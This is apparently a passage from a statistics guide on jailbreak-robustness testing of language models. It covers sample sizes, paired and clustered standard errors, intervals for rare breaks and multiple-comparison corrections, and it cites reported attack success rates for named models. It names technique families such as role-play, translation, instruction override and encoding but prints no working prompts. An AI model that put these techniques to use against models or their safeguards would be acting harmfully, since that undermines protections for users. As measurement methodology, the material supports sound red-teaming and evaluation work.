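The unpaired p-value for the same claim was 0.09, a clear failure, whereas the paired result is borderline. The candidate is non-inferior within 3 points under the 90% rule but undecided under the 95% rule, because Tango's 95% interval runs from 0.9 to 3.1 points and so extends past the 3-point margin. If the true difference is 2 points and 6% of pairs are discordant, about 4,680 paired attacks would give an 80% chance of passing the 95% rule, compared with 8,838 attacks per model without pairing.

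### Sending each attack more than once

Because models respond randomly, testers can send each attack several times and average the results. Miller separates two sources of error to show how much this helps. Let x be an attack's own chance of breaking the model on one try. With n attacks and K tries of each, the variance of the estimated rate is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) measures how much x differs between attacks. E[σ²] is the average variance between tries of the same attack, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the average of x(1 − x). More tries per attack reduce only the contribution from E[σ²].

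The gain depends on what produces the average rate. The table shows three ways a model could have a 5% one-shot rate and gives the standard error, in percentage points, for 2,000 attacks in each case.

| Tries per attack | Every attack has a 5% chance | One attack in ten has a 50% chance, the rest none | One attack in 20 always works, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
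| 5 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.49 |

In the first case, retrying an attack is as informative as trying a new one, but in the last case, retrying adds no information. You can't tell which case applies by trying each attack once, because all three produce about 100 breaks.

If creating a new attack costs no more than repeating an old one, it is better to spend the budget on new attacks. Repeating attacks makes sense when they are expensive to create, such as when skilled people write them by hand. If creating an attack costs c times as much as sending it once, the variance for a fixed budget is lowest when K, the number of tries per attack, is about √(c × E[σ²]/Var(x)). In the middle case of the table, with c = 100, K is between 10 and 11.

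Counting repeated tries of the same attack as separate attacks makes the standard error too small. In the middle case, five tries of each of 2,000 attacks produce 10,000 outcomes, and treating those as independent gives a standard error of 0.22 points when the true figure is 0.37. Testers should average the tries for each attack and calculate the standard error from the 2,000 averages. The mean of those averages estimates the one-shot rate, not a best-of-K rate.

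Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove randomness without repeating each attack, unless testers want to study the model at that temperature. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely response, so an attack that works 30% of the time at the normal setting may always fail, and one that works 70% of the time may always succeed. This turns the randomness between tries into a fixed difference between attacks, which repetition cannot average out, and it may also change the overall success rate.

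Testers can also use repeated runs to check the error calculation. Kaplan ran the same questions twice on each of 40 model versions and compared each version with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. On the three sets of questions, two, one and none of the 40 intervals did. Jailbreak testers can run the same check on the reference model. If a model often differs significantly from itself, the standard errors are too small or something changed between the runs.

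### Intervals for rare breaks

The sample-size formulas and the usual interval both assume that the observed rate follows a roughly normal distribution, which fails when breaks are rare. Suppose a model's true rate is 1% and testers send 100 attacks. There is a 37% chance that none succeeds. The usual interval then has zero width, as it does for DeepSeek R1's 50 breaks in 50 attacks, so it excludes the true 1% rate. In this example, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time contain it only about 63% of the time.

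Bowyer and colleagues tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but much less often when the true rate was near zero, as it is for well-defended models. In their paper's title, they warn about evaluations with "fewer than a few hundred" data points, but for rare events the number of breaks is a better guide than the number of attacks. With a true rate of 0.1%, even 2,000 attacks produce no breaks about 14% of the time.

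They recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate. The usual formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate. The Wilson interval instead contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, with the standard error calculated from p itself. For z = 1.96 and an observed rate r, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

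If two of 200 attacks break a model, the usual 95% interval for the attack success rate runs from −0.4% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates. The Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the exact interval runs from 0.1% to 3.6%. The exact interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary.

Some researchers prefer a Bayesian method for comparing two models on small samples. It first treats every attack success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely for each model, then updates both distributions with the test results. The updated distributions give a 95% interval for the difference in success rates and the probability that the candidate is less robust. If three of 200 attacks break the candidate and none of 200 breaks the reference, that probability is about 94%.

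Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.25 for the same data. This doesn't conflict with the Bayesian figure, because only the Bayesian figure is a probability about the models, and it depends on the starting assumption. That assumption treats a true rate of 80% as no less likely than 1%, which is odd for a model trained to refuse. Another standard starting distribution, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight near 0 and 1 and raises the probability to about 97%. When there are only a handful of breaks, testers who use the Bayesian method should report the result under more than one starting distribution.

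### Non-inferiority with few breaks or none

Rare breaks cause a similar problem in non-inferiority tests. Suppose the margin is 1 percentage point and testers send 500 attacks to each model. Two attacks break the reference and three break the candidate. The observed rates are 0.4% and 0.6%, and the standard error of the difference, calculated from these rates, is 0.45 points. The difference of 0.2 points is 1.79 standard errors below the margin, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.036, so the candidate seems to pass at the 5% level.

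But under the null hypothesis the candidate is at least 1 point worse, which would usually mean more breaks and so more variation. The Farrington-Manning test (1990) accounts for this by calculating the standard error from the two rates that best fit the data while differing by exactly the margin. Here those rates are 0.26% and 1.26%, which give a standard error of 0.55 points. The difference is then only 1.46 standard errors below the margin, so the p-value is 0.072 and the candidate fails. Tango's method does the same for paired results.

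When successful jailbreaks are rare, this test needs more attacks than the ordinary formula gives. If both models have a true jailbreak rate of 1% and the margin is 1 percentage point, the ordinary formula gives 1,554 attacks per model for 80% power. Using the Farrington-Manning standard error for the significance threshold raises that to about 1,770.

If none of n independent attacks breaks the model, testers can still put an upper limit on the true break rate, p. The chance of no breaks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives a limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This limit is called the rule of three. With no breaks in 300 attacks, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below about 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks with no breaks. A single break raises the limit to about 4.7/n. For no breaks, the upper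 end of a two-sided 95% interval is 3.7/n, slightly higher than the rule of three gives, because it leaves only 2.5% in that tail.

The rule also covers a comparison in which neither model breaks, where the naive standard error is again zero. The hardest case to rule out is a reference model that never breaks and a candidate that breaks at a rate equal to the margin. With a 1-point margin, that candidate would survive 300 attacks with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. So 300 attacks on each model with no breaks are just enough to show non-inferiority within 1 point at the 5% level. A 0.5-point margin takes about 600. This calculation does not test whether the attacks were strong enough to be informative.

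### 1.4% against 2.3%

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on leading AI models, includes a benchmark of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the reported chance that a single attempt would succeed was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol's rate is about 1.6 times as high, which sounds like a substantial loss of robustness.

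If these were the true rates, the calculation for an unpaired test would be:

n = 7.85 × (0.014 × 0.986 + 0.023 × 0.977) / 0.009² ≈ 3,500

An 80% chance of detecting the gap would require about 3,500 independent attacks per model, and a 90% chance would require about 4,700. With 1,000 attacks per model, the chance would be about 32%. At that sample size, observed rates of 1.4% and 2.3% would give an interval for the difference of −0.3 to 2.1 points, so it would remain uncertain which model is less robust.

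An observed gap of exactly 0.9 points would be significant at about 1,720 attacks per model, half the planned number. But a test of that size would have only 50% power, because the observed gap would be smaller than the true one about half the time.

Sending both models the same attacks could considerably reduce the number needed. If every attack that broke Astra also broke Sol, about 860 attacks would give 80% power. If half of the attacks that broke Astra also broke Sol, the discordant share (the share of attacks that break exactly one model) would be 2.3%, and the test would need about 2,220 attacks.

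The number of attacks needed changes quickly with the size of the gap, as other results on the same site show. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 5.7% on the chemical benchmark, compared with Astra's 1.4%, and distinguishing the two takes about 290 independent attacks per model. On Gray Swan's biological benchmark, Astra and Sol scored 2.9% and 3.3%, and detecting a true gap of that size would take about 29,500 per model.

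A company considering replacing Astra with Sol would more likely want to know whether the loss in robustness is smaller than its margin. If the true chemical rates are 1.4% and 2.3%, showing non-inferiority with a 2-point margin takes about 2,350 independent attacks per model at 80% power. With a 1-point margin it takes about 285,000, because the true difference of 0.9 points is so close to the margin.

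## Attacks that share a technique are not independent

The paired calculation gave the invented comparison an interval of 0.9 to 3.1 points and a p-value of 0.0003. It treats the 2,000 attacks as 2,000 separate pieces of evidence, but the testers built them from only 20 techniques. Suppose the candidate's 40 extra breaks fall across those techniques as follows, where each number is the candidate's breaks minus the reference model's on the same 100 requests:

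20, 12, 8, 6, 4, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, −2, −2, −3, −5, −7

The first technique alone accounts for a surplus of 20. With a different set of 20 techniques, the testers might have missed that one or found two like it. The paired interval does not include this source of variation.

### Why outcomes cluster

Attacks that share a technique usually exploit the same weakness, so a few results predict the rest fairly well. Attacks that use fictional framing, for example, will fail on most requests if the developer has trained the model against them, and many will work otherwise.

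Sharing a technique across attacks matters for a comparison when the gap between the models also depends on the technique. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports results for 200 HarmBench requests that were translated into dozens of languages and rephrased. The original English requests broke Llama-3.3-70B 13.0% of the time and never broke Olmo-3.1-32B, while the translated versions broke Llama 5.3% of the time and Olmo 13.7%. A tester using only English would therefore have found Llama 13 points less robust, while one using only translations would have found it about 8 points more robust. Wrapping requests in ten standard jailbreaks raised the average success rate for Llama but produced no clear increase for Olmo.

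Outcomes also cluster by request, because models' safeguards are weak on some topics and many techniques succeed on those. Neuwinger and colleagues built a benchmark of 216,486 prompts in 60 languages from the 200 requests, but it covers only 200 harmful tasks. Variants of the same task can have different outcomes, though. The researchers made templates by replacing the harmful words in a request with blanks, then filled the blanks in several ways. Templates that broke a model with some fillings but not others produced 60–100% of the unsafe answers. A second filling therefore adds information, but less than a new task would.

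When red-teamers write the attacks by hand, outcomes cluster by person, because red-teamers differ in skill and favour different tricks. If different people attack the two models, a difference in skill can look like a difference in robustness, so each red-teamer should attack both models.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Let D be the paired outcome of one attack: 1 if it breaks only the candidate, −1 if it breaks only the reference model, and 0 if both models give the same result. The average of D over all attacks is the difference, d. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the values of D for two attacks that use the same technique. It is also the share of D's total variance that comes from differences between techniques.

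The variance of a sum equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. If D has variance σ², a technique with m attacks contributes m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) covariances of ρσ². Adding up T independent techniques and dividing by n², where n = Tm is the number of attacks, gives

Var(d) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The first factor is the variance for independent attacks. The bracket is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. It rises from 1 when ρ is 0 to m when ρ is 1, at which point 100 attacks with one technique provide only as much information as a single attack.

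The effective sample size is n divided by the design effect. For example, if ten red-teamers each write 50 attacks and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 500 attacks then give about as much information as 85 independent ones.

### The clustered standard error of a paired difference

Testers don't have to know ρ in advance, because they can calculate the standard error from the results. Miller gives this formula for paired outcomes in clusters, with D_ti for the outcome of attack i in technique t:

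SE = (1/n) × √(Σ_t Σ_i Σ_j (D_ti − d)(D_tj − d))

For each technique, the double sum over i and j multiplies every deviation from the average by every other, and by itself. That is just the square of the technique's total deviation. If every technique has m attacks, the total deviation is m(d_t − d), where d_t is the technique's own gap between the models. The m's cancel, leaving

SE = √(Σ_t (d_t − d)²) / T

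This version is slightly too small when there are few techniques. The usual correction replaces T with √(T(T − 1)), which turns the formula into s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the technique gaps. The calculation therefore needs only the 20 numbers listed above.

Their average is 2 points. The squared deviations from it sum to 684, so s = √(684/19) = 6 points, and the standard error is 6/√20 = 1.34 points. Dividing by 20 instead of 19 would give a standard error of 1.31. With only 20 techniques, the 95% interval should also use the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in s. The multiplier for 19 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of techniques) is 2.09 instead of 1.96.

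The interval now runs from −0.8 to 4.8 points, and the p-value is 0.15. The testers can no longer say that the candidate is less robust against techniques in general. They can't show non-inferiority with a 3-point margin either, since the one-sided p-value for that test is 0.23.

The paired standard error was 0.55 points, so the design effect is (1.34/0.55)², or about 6. Solving 1 + 99ρ = 6 gives a correlation of about 0.05. Even this small correlation has a large effect because each attack shares its technique with 99 others, and the covariances add up. The 2,000 attacks give about as much precision as 330 independent ones.

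Some of the variation between techniques is noise. If all the attacks were independent, the technique gaps would still have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, because each gap is measured on only 100 requests. Removing that noise from the observed standard deviation of 6 points leaves about 5.5 points of real variation.

Testers should calculate the correlation from D rather than from either model's breaks alone. Suppose 19 techniques never work and the twentieth breaks both models on every request. Each model's rate is 5% with a clustered standard error of 5 points, but the difference between the models is zero for every technique. Clustering therefore makes each rate very uncertain but doesn't affect the comparison.

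### How large the effect is in real evaluations

Miller compared clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks the same maths questions in several languages. The design effect is the squared ratio of the clustered to the naive standard error. The correlations in the last column are calculated with the formula above, assuming that all groups are the same size. This is only roughly true for DROP and RACE-H.

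| Benchmark | Questions per group | Clustered error ÷ naive error | Design effect | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 3.05 | 9.3 | 0.54 |
| MGSM | 10 | 1.88 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 0.09 |
| Invented comparison | 100 | 2.46 | 6.0 | 0.05 |

The correlations aren't directly comparable, because the first three rows describe one model's score and the last describes a difference between two models. The group sizes are more useful, because jailbreak tests often apply each technique to dozens or hundreds of requests. In groups that large, a correlation of 0.05 widens the margin of error more than MGSM's 0.28 does in groups of ten.

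In the study of fine-tuned models, Kaplan treated each question as the independent unit and measured uncertainty by resampling whole questions together with all their paraphrases. Two of the study's three tests had 30 questions, each in six paraphrases, or 180 prompts per test. If answers to paraphrases of the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 3.5, and the 180 prompts would provide as much information as about 51 independent prompts.

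Few evaluations take this much care. Kaplan cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small, so the correct ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. Many papers don't give standard errors at all. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

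### Techniques, not prompts, set the sample size

Running more requests through the same 20 techniques narrows the interval very little. More requests reduce the noise in each technique's gap, but not the 5.5 points of real variation between techniques. Even with unlimited requests, the standard error would fall only from 1.34 to 1.23 points, and the effective sample size would never exceed T/ρ, or about 390 attacks.

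For planning, the formula from the independent case still works if the technique is the unit:

T = (zα + zβ)² × s² / (M − δ)²

With s = 6 points, showing non-inferiority at a 3-point margin when the models are equal on average takes 7.85 × 36/9 = 31.4 techniques for 80% power. Allowing for the t-distribution adds about two, which brings the total to 34 after rounding up. A test for a difference again uses δ² in place of (M − δ)², so detecting a true 2-point difference takes 73 techniques with the same allowance.

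The table gives the numbers for other designs. It assumes that each technique gets its own sample of requests, so that clustering by request doesn't add to the error.

| Requests per technique | Techniques for non-inferiority at 3 points | Total attacks | Techniques to detect 2 points | Total attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78 | 780 | 173 | 1,730 |
| 25 | 49 | 1,225 | 106 | 2,650 |
| 100 | 34 | 3,400 | 73 | 7,300 |
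| 400 | 30 | 12,000 | 65 | 26,000 |
| Unlimited | 29 | | 62 | |

Spreading attacks over more techniques reduces the total number of attacks needed, but each new technique takes work to find and set up. Between 25 and 100 requests per technique is a reasonable compromise here. Going from 100 to 400 requests per technique more than triples the number of attacks and saves only four techniques in the non-inferiority test.

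Miller's version of the sample-size formula for clustered questions is easy to misuse. For the 2-point difference, it gives about 7,060 attacks, which is correct only if the testers keep 100 requests per technique and add about 50 new techniques. If they instead ran 353 requests through each of the same 20 techniques, their power would rise from about 29% to only about 32%.

The plan also depends on the standard deviation, s, which a small test estimates poorly. If s is 6 points across 20 techniques, its 95% confidence interval is about 4.6 to 8.8 points, so testing for non-inferiority could require anywhere from 20 to 69 techniques.

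### A fixed list or a sample

The analysis so far treats the 20 techniques as a sample from a wider population. The testers could instead treat them as a fixed list and make a claim about those 20 only. Uncertainty then comes from the choice of requests, so the request becomes the unit of analysis. For each of the 100 requests, the testers average D over the 20 techniques, then find the standard deviation of these 100 averages. If it is 8 points, the standard error is 8/√100 = 0.8 points.

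If both the techniques and the requests are samples, the variance is the sum of the two clustered variances minus the variance for independent attacks, which the sum counts twice. The standard error is then √(1.34² + 0.8² − 0.55²), or 1.46 points.

| The claim covers | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| These 20 techniques, on requests of this kind | 0.80 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Techniques of this kind, on these 100 requests | 1.34 | −0.8 to 4.8 |
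| Techniques of this kind, on requests of this kind | 1.46 | −1.1 to 5.1 |

The testers can say that the candidate is less robust to these 20 techniques, but not that it is less robust to jailbreaks of this kind in general. The narrower claim may be enough for a company that has to patch its defences against a known list of attacks.

Most people who compare models want the wider claim. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* notes that people report a score on particular test items because they expect it to generalise, and rarely because they care about those items.

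Testers do not choose jailbreak techniques at random. They use the ones that are famous, easy to automate or already in their software, and there is no complete list to draw from because attackers keep inventing more. The wider interval, which assumes random sampling of techniques, therefore has no strict justification. It is still better than the narrower interval because it includes the variation between the techniques tested, which the narrower one leaves out. It is best read as a minimum for the uncertainty about new techniques, which may differ from published ones in ways that no formula can capture.

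Testers can make the assumption more realistic by sampling at random from a list, for example by picking 20 of 200 published techniques. Their interval then applies to a real population. They should also check whether the techniques are distinct. Twenty techniques that include 12 versions of role-play may behave more like nine, in which case the testers should treat the 12 versions as one cluster.

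Even a precise average gap is a poor predictor of the gap for any one technique. In the invented comparison, if the gaps are roughly normally distributed, the gap for a new technique could plausibly be anywhere from 10 points in the candidate's favour to 14 points against it.

### 94% against 8%

In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of openly malicious requests under "a common jailbreaking technique", compared with 8% for US reference models. It concludes that DeepSeek's models are "far more susceptible to jailbreaking attacks than U.S. models".

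The announcement doesn't give the number of requests or techniques behind the figures. The number of requests hardly matters with a gap this large. Even if each model had received only ten requests, and nine had broken DeepSeek's model and one the American model, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 0.001. The finding is about as secure as a jailbreak comparison can be for this technique.

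The number of techniques is a bigger problem. The wording suggests there was only one, and the clustered standard error can't be calculated from a single technique because the formula divides by T − 1, which is zero. Adding more requests wouldn't fix this. Olmo and Llama swapped places when Neuwinger and colleagues translated the prompts, and the same could happen here.

The direction of CAISI's result probably holds for jailbreaks in general, although the 86-point gap may be specific to the technique. For the average gap to be zero, other techniques would have to break the American models far more often than DeepSeek's. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, that is possible only for techniques that DeepSeek's model mostly resists, and other tests of the company's models give little sign of such techniques. Cisco's algorithm broke the original R1 on every request, and FAR.AI broke the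 later V4-Pro almost every time. These tests used different models and methods and aren't a random sample, but like CAISI's, they found DeepSeek's models easy to break.

News coverage of the evaluation doesn't establish how many techniques it used. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models gave detailed harmful answers in 95–100% of tests with "public jailbreak prompts", compared with 5–12% for US models. The plural "prompts" might mean several techniques. But these figures come from the same evaluation, so they aren't independent confirmation.

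The phrase "U.S. models" also generalises from a sample of four models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Models from one developer tend to share safety training, so they form clusters too. Meta's Llama 3.1, which is also American, was jailbroken on 48 of 50 requests in Cisco's test. A claim about American models is well supported only for the particular ones CAISI tested. CAISI was more careful in a disclaimer, quoted by MeriTalk, that including a model in the report does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general".

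CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested each model on 30 malicious cybersecurity requests, first plainly and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is a fixed-list design with the added problem that the best technique is picked after all of them have been tried. The result describes an attacker who can choose from those 30 jailbreaks, and having only 30 requests limits its precision. Two models with rates of 10% and 20% would be only about 1.1 naive standard errors apart. A benchmark of this size can therefore establish a gap like 94% against 8%, but not the much smaller gaps between most well-defended models.

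### Choosing a method when techniques are few

The t-interval on technique gaps, used above, is the simplest method. It needs one number per technique and works well when the techniques have similar numbers of attacks and no single gap is much larger than the rest. It accounts for having few techniques by using a larger multiplier, which is 2.78 with five techniques and 12.7 with two.

A cluster bootstrap calculates the interval by simulation instead of a formula. The testers draw 20 techniques at random from their 20, allowing repeats, keep all 100 attacks for each one drawn, and calculate the difference between the models. They repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Kaplan's resampling of whole questions follows the same principle. The bootstrap doesn't assume a symmetrical distribution, which helps when one technique has a gap of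 20 points. For the invented comparison, it gives an interval of about −0.4 to 4.8 points. The lower end is closer to zero than the t-interval's, partly because of that asymmetry and partly because this bootstrap tends to understate the uncertainty when there are few clusters. With fewer than about 30 techniques, it shouldn't be the only method.

The wild bootstrap, which was designed for small numbers of clusters, keeps every technique and randomly flips the signs of the gaps instead. If the models were equally robust and the gaps were symmetrical around zero, a gap of 12 points would be just as likely as a gap of −12. The testers flip the signs of the 20 gaps in every possible combination and count how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed 2 points. This happens in 17% of combinations, so the p-value is 0.17, close to the t-test's 0.15. To test non-inferiority,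 they first subtract the margin from every gap, then count only the averages at least as far below zero as the observed average after the subtraction.

With only five techniques, this method cannot reach significance at the 5% level, however many requests the test includes. Five techniques have 32 possible combinations of signs, and the two most extreme are those in which the candidate does worse on all five or better on all five. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06.

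A mixed model is the most flexible option. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend these models for AI benchmarks after testing them on simulated data and on results from 22 language models. For jailbreaks, a mixed model could take this form:

log-odds of a break = a + b × C + u_t + v_t × C + w_r

C is 1 for the candidate model and 0 for the reference model, so b measures the average gap. The term u_t lets some techniques work better than others on both models, and w_r does the same for requests. The term v_t lets the gap vary by technique. The statistical model treats u, v and w as random draws, usually from normal distributions, and estimates how widely they vary.

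Leaving out v_t would repeat the original mistake. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, uses one random term per prompt, equivalent to u_t, to account for repeated use of the same prompt. That term allows some prompts to be harder than others, but the analysis still assumes that a change of test conditions shifts the log-odds equally for every prompt. If jailbreak testers used the same structure for techniques, they would be treating the 20-point gap and the −7-point gap as noise around one common effect, and their interval would be far too narrow.

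Mixed models can give narrower intervals and more detail, but they require stronger assumptions. NIST describes two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. On one set, models did much better on some questions than on others but were fairly consistent on each question. On the other set, scores varied less from question to question, and repeated answers to the same question were less consistent. Two jailbreak techniques with the same success rate could differ in the same way, which matters when attackers can retry.

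NIST's gains in precision may not carry over to a comparison of two models on 20 techniques. The variation in the gap between techniques matters most, and testers have to estimate it from 20 values whichever analysis they use. The mixed model also gives b as a log-odds ratio for a typical technique and request, so testers whose margin is in percentage points have to convert it by averaging the predicted rates over all techniques and requests. For a balanced design like the invented comparison, the t-interval is a more direct way to estimate the gap, with the sign-flipping test as a check. A mixed model is worth the extra work when techniques have very different numbers of attacks, or when testers have results from many models.

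## Comparing many models, categories and techniques at once

The invented comparison has two models and one overall difference. Most published comparisons cover more models, and many also report results separately for each harm category or technique. Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false finding.

Five independent tests of equally robust models at the 5% level have a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one false finding, and 20 tests have a 64% chance. The FDA calls this problem multiplicity and warns that unadjusted comparisons can raise the rate of false conclusions about a drug above the level researchers intended.

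When testers compare every pair in a group of models, each model appears in several pairs, so false findings tend to occur together. If seven models are equally robust, the chance of at least one false finding among their 21 pairs is about 44%, compared with 66% for 21 independent tests.

### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

Suppose testers compare the candidate with the reference model in five harm categories and get p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. Without correction, four of the differences are significant. Three standard procedures replace the usual limit of 0.05 with stricter ones:

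| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant | 0.01, significant |
| 0.011 | 0.01, not significant | 0.0125, significant | 0.02, significant |
| 0.020 | 0.01, not significant | 0.0167, not significant | 0.03, significant |
| 0.045 | 0.01, not significant | not tested | 0.04, not significant |
| 0.30 | 0.01, not significant | not tested | 0.05, not significant |

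The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. With five tests, each has at most a 1% chance of a false finding, so the chance of any false finding is at most 5%.

Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The limit can rise because a false finding is only possible where the null hypothesis is true. If k of the null hypotheses are true, the limit is at most 0.05/k when the procedure reaches the first of them, and the chance that any of their k p-values falls below 0.05/k is at most 5%. Holm never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni, and its guarantee holds however the tests are related, as Neuhof and Benjamini point out in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except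 that it is easier to calculate.

With five tests, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/5. The largest p-value at or below its threshold is significant, and so is every smaller one. The procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the average share of findings that are false, rather than the chance of making any false finding. The standard proof covers tests that are independent or positively related.

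### Accusations and screening

A public statement that a named model is less robust can damage its developer, so the chance of making even one false accusation should be small. Holm's method suits this purpose. If an organisation used Benjamini-Hochberg instead and published 100 findings, about five could be false, and readers wouldn't know which ones.

Benjamini-Hochberg suits a team that is screening hundreds of combinations of models and techniques for weaknesses to investigate. If five of 100 findings are false leads, the team loses only some time by retesting them all. The FDA doesn't ask drug trials to adjust exploratory outcomes for multiple comparisons, because researchers generally don't use those outcomes to support definitive conclusions. A jailbreak team should retest a lead on new attacks before using it to claim that a model is less robust.

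Testers also have to decide which tests to correct together. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use images, ran about thirty tests but applied the Holm correction separately to groups of three. The paper describes this as generous compared with correcting all thirty together. If ten independent groups each have a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one is about 40%. Correcting within a group is reasonable for a claim about that group alone, but a claim such as "we found a weakness" could rest on any of the thirty tests, so it needs a correction for all of them.

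### Seven models and 21 pairs

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven open-weight models with the same 250 attacks, 50 for each of five techniques: direct requests, role-play, hypothetical framing, attempts to override the model's instructions, and obfuscation, such as encoding the request. It found significant differences in 14 of the 21 pairs of models. It did not correct for multiple comparisons, on the grounds that the work was exploratory.

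The published rates are enough to recalculate the tests. The number of significant pairs depends on the correction and on whether the unit of analysis is the attack or the technique:

| Correction | Significant pairs, attack as the unit | Significant pairs, technique as the unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 10 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 14 | 5 |
| Holm | 13 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 13 | 2 |

With the attack as the unit of analysis, the choice of correction for multiple comparisons changes the result for only one pair of models. The three least robust models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.2-3B) have rates of about 40%, while the other four have rates between 11% and 22%. All 12 pairs between the two groups have p-values below 0.0001. The pair that depends on the correction is Gemma2-9B (18.4%) and Phi-4-14B (11.2%), whose p-value of 0.023 is significant under Benjamini-Hochberg but not under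 Holm.

A claim about jailbreaks in general should use the technique as the unit of analysis, and a t-test on the five technique gaps gives much weaker results. The study emphasises that Llama-3.1-8B's rate is 24 points higher than its predecessor Llama-3-8B's. The gap is positive for all five techniques, but its p-value of 0.007 is above the limit set by Holm's correction.

Only two pairs remain significant under Holm, Llama-3.1-8B against Phi-4-14B and Mistral-7B against Gemma2-9B. Mistral's gap with Phi-4 is larger than its gap with Gemma2 (28.4 points against 21.2), but it is not significant because the gap with Phi-4 varies more between techniques. Five techniques give a poor estimate of that variation, so which pairs remain significant is partly luck. The study supports a firm ranking of groups of models on these five techniques, but it provides very little evidence about how the models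 would rank on others.

### Leaderboards with more than a thousand pairs

The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of models. The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched in *Toward a safer future* (2026) covers 56 models, which make 56 × 55/2 = 1,540 pairs. If all 56 models were equally safe, uncorrected tests at the 5% level would produce about 77 significant differences.

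With a correction for multiple comparisons, the number of attacks needed per model grows much more slowly than the number of pairs. To detect a difference between true attack success rates of 5% and 7% with 80% power, a single unpaired comparison needs about 2,200 independent attacks per model. With Bonferroni correction for all pairs, seven models need about 4,200 attacks each and 56 models need about 7,000. The growth is slow because chance alone is far less likely to produce a modestly larger difference.

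The Safety Index combines five evaluations into a score that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, so a significant gap on it would not necessarily be a gap in jailbreak robustness. The relevant result is from the one evaluation that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and open-weight models without separate safety filters, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing a service, including any filters it applies, with a model on its own.

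Even a large benchmark may not separate models that rank next to each other. Chandrahas compared all 36 pairs of nine models on a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for the 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The naive formula gives uncorrected p-values between about 0.02 and 0.03 for those three gaps, so all three would be significant with no correction or with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

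### How uncertain a rank is

A leaderboard usually gives each model a single rank, even when its score could easily be higher or lower than its neighbour's. A confidence set for a rank lists all the ranks that the data allow. To construct one for a model in a group of N, testers:

1. Compare it with every other model, with a correction for multiple tests.
2. Count the models that are significantly more robust. The best possible rank is one more than that count.
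3. Count the models that are significantly less robust. The worst possible rank is N minus that count.

For example, Phi-4-14B has the lowest attack success rate of the seven models in the study above. With the attack as the unit and Holm's correction, no model is significantly more robust and four are significantly less robust. Its rank could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 3. The sets for all seven models are:

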